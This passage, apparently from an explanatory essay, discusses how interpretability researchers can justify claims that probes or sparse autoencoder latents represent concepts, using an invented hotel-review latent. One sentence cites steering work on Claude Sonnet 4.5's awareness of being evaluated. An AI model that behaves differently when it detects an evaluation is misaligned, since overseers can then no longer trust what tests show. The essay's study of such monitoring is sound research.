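where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. If half the reviews complain about noise, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an error of 0.3 bits on new reviews indicates that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits.

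To test use, the researcher changes the activations so that plausible probes for $Z$ become less certain while probes for other properties give the same answers. If the model uses $Z$, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its answer may be worse, but the change isn't evidence that it was using information about singular and plural.

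To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead moves the activations towards the correct value of $Z$ and checks whether the output improves. If BERT wrongly represented "waltzes" as a verb, correcting this should make it rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. A model with no information about parts of speech would not be misrepresenting the word, because it would not represent the word's part of speech at all.

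The requirement to leave other properties alone matters a great deal for L. R5 praises a quiet room, yet L is active on it. Suppose the model predicts too low a rating for R5, and switching L off corrects the prediction. One could say that L misrepresented R5 as a complaint, or that L correctly represented a word for sound and later layers were wrong to take off stars for it. By Harding's standard, the experiment doesn't support the first description, because switching L off changes what the activations indicate about both properties. To support it, the researcher would need a change that affected "complaint" and left "word for sound" alone.

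Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees. Evidence for a representation can therefore be stronger or weaker.

Research on whether language models have beliefs has developed similarly. As Williams and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell found that a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones, and presented this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes often learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, and that a state is a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then tested more varied statements and changed the activations along the direction their probe had found, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better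 evidence than a probe's accuracy, though it doesn't settle whether "belief" is the right word for what they changed.

Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature covers Harding's first two conditions, and some philosophers would also leave out the third, that misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, though its condition about information is almost identical to Harding's. It also objects to tying representation to a task, since "the model represents noise when rating hotels" is less general, and so explains less, than "the model represents noise". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), however, describes a network that almost matches a known algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents them, and this may help to explain why it gives the wrong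 answer. The third condition is worth keeping for anyone checking labels, because without the possibility of error a researcher could always change L's label to fit whatever L did.

### Latent L under four definitions

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a definition before they run any tests. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) derived its tests from criteria in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. The models met several of the criteria but failed the ones about causation. A study that tested only the other criteria could have reported that neural networks learn concepts.

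The table applies the four rival definitions to L. Its results are invented, and each permitted sentence assumes that the experiment succeeded.

| A concept is | A study could write | Evidence it needs | It may not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of items | "On this website, L is active on 94% of the reviews that use a word for sound and 3% of the rest." | Readers' labels for a random sample of the website's reviews | "L detects words for sound in any text." |
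| A hidden cause of the data | "Under our assumptions, L recovers how much guests had sound on their minds, up to scale." | Reviews in which that cause changes and the others do not, and a proof that such data single it out | "The autoencoder has found the true causes of hotel reviews." |
| A structure inside the model | "Switching L off raises predicted ratings by 0.3 stars on these reviews, and comparable random changes do not." | Interventions on L and on random directions of the same size | "L is the model's mechanism for judging noise." |
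| Something a person can recognise and name | "After ten examples, 18 of 20 hotel managers could predict L on most new reviews." | A test of those managers on reviews they have not seen, including edited ones | "L is interpretable." |

To study a concept defined as a hidden cause, a hotel chain could choose half its guests at random and, before they write their reviews, ask them whether they heard anything at night. The question would make them think about sound without changing the rooms or the prices. But it might also make them think about sleep. The assumption that only one cause changed would then be false, and the conclusion might be wrong.

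The sentences in the last column could all be true, but the study has not shown them. Further work could support some of them. For example, tests on novels, emails and news reports would support a broader claim about where L detects words for sound, but tests on more hotel reviews would not, however many were used.

Success in one row also doesn't imply success in another. L could match words for sound perfectly even if the later layers ignored it. It could change the ratings even if no manager could learn to predict it. Managers' learning to predict L would not make it a hidden cause, because they could equally well learn to predict a blend of noise and price.

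Under the working definition, using a word for sound is a concept regardless of what L does, so a study has to show that L represents it. This requires L to match the concept well on varied reviews, as in the first row, and to affect the model's output, as in the third. The effect also has to be the one we would expect from information about words for sound.

### Latents as measurements of texts

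Some researchers use latents to measure what is in a collection of texts and have no interest in the model itself. Carlson (2025) developed such a method for economists in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. In a typical application, an economist gives some participants a piece of information, asks everyone an open question, and wants to know how the information changed the answers without deciding in advance what to look for.

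The method passes each answer through a language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder and records which latents are active anywhere in it. Each answer becomes a list of roughly 10,000 zeros and ones. For latent $j$, the estimated effect of the information is

$$\hat{\tau}_j = \bar{c}_j^{\,\text{informed}} - \bar{c}_j^{\,\text{others}},$$

the share of answers that activate the latent among participants who received the information, minus the share among those who did not.

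Testing so many latents produces many false discoveries. If the information had no effect, 10,000 separate tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about 500. Carlson therefore limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. With $k = 10$ and a 5% limit, the chance of ten or more false discoveries is at most about 5% in large samples. This is less strict than limiting the chance of even one false discovery to almost zero, so the method can find more real effects. Carlson proves that it works even with far more latents than answers.

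A language model then writes labels for only the latents that passed. It bases them on the economist's texts, because the labels supplied with an autoencoder are usually poor when the texts differ from the autoencoder's training data. Carlson then tests the labels on held-out answers. When Carlson applied the method to three published studies, it reproduced some of their findings and added new ones.

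A claim of this kind needs no evidence that the language model uses the latent, because it would still hold if the model ignored the latent completely. Even a latent from a network with random weights could support such a claim if it reliably responded to one word. It also matters less whether the latent would appear in a second autoencoder. If informed participants' answers activate it more often, that is a fact about their answers, though the measurement is less useful if nobody else can reproduce it with a different instrument.

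The label still affects what a study can conclude. Suppose a hotel chain soundproofs half its hotels, chosen at random, and collects 1,000 reviews from each half. In the ordinary hotels, 200 guests complain about noise and 50 praise the quiet, all using words for sound. In the soundproofed hotels, 50 complain and 200 praise the quiet. L is active on 250 reviews in each group, so the estimated effect of soundproofing on L is zero. This is correct if L is labelled "uses a word for sound", because guests in both groups mention sound equally often. But if L were labelled "noise complaints", the chain would conclude that soundproofing had not reduced complaints, when they had fallen by three-quarters.

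### Judging a method by its results

Other researchers think much of this care over definitions is unnecessary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasises tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

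The argument for this approach is strong, because a useful task shows clearly when a method fails, whereas reconstruction error and label scores can look good even when an autoencoder has learned little of interest. If a probe catches more harmful requests than a keyword search does, it is useful whether or not anyone agrees that it has found a concept. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's post, cites work that used simple steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, as evidence that simple tools can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss.

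Practical research may also encourage more modest claims. In Joshi and colleagues' survey, 35% of the claims in the average applied paper went beyond the evidence, compared with 64% in the average paper on circuit discovery. The survey included only seven applied papers, but the difference makes sense, because a result such as "the probe caught 90% of the harmful requests" gives researchers little reason to make claims about what the model thinks.

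Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose a hotel chain uses L to decide which guests to phone with an apology. In its city hotels, 80 of every 100 reviews that activate L are complaints, so the system works well. Then the chain opens a group of country retreats that it advertises as silent. Although L has not changed, 85 of every 100 reviews that activate it there praise the silence, so most of the apologies go to satisfied guests. A researcher could have predicted this problem from knowing that L responded to words for sound, but not from its success in the city alone.

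Joshi and colleagues cite such failures in real models. Edits to a model's knowledge disappeared when someone rephrased the question, and probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents failed on new kinds of data. The review of the team's post raises a related worry, Goodhart's law, by which a proxy task becomes more likely to diverge from the goal it stands for the harder researchers optimise it.

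A pragmatist can answer that the chain should have tested L on reviews from the retreats. This is right when such reviews are available, but it does not help when nobody can yet sample the new conditions, such as the behaviour of a more capable model in a situation that its developers have not imagined. The causal approach is also unproven in such cases. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and they no longer hold if the new data break those assumptions. Joshi and colleagues say that their approach can help predict which changes in conditions will cause failures, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested such predictions in advance.

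They also concede that weaker evidence is sometimes enough. A method that succeeds without a guarantee may be enough for exploratory work, and different tasks need different degrees of identification. A representation used to classify hotels as noisy or quiet can mix noise with price in any reversible linear way, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing. A researcher who wants to steer a model towards complaints about value for money, which involve both noise and price, may need only the plane that contains the noise and price directions. Changing what the model has stored about a hotel's noise without changing what it has stored about the price requires a separate direction for noise.

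Some tasks involve no new conditions. A chain that wants to sort last year's 5,000 reviews once can have someone check L on 200 of them, chosen at random, and use it if it is accurate enough. The archive will not change, so accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of accuracy on the rest, whatever L means.
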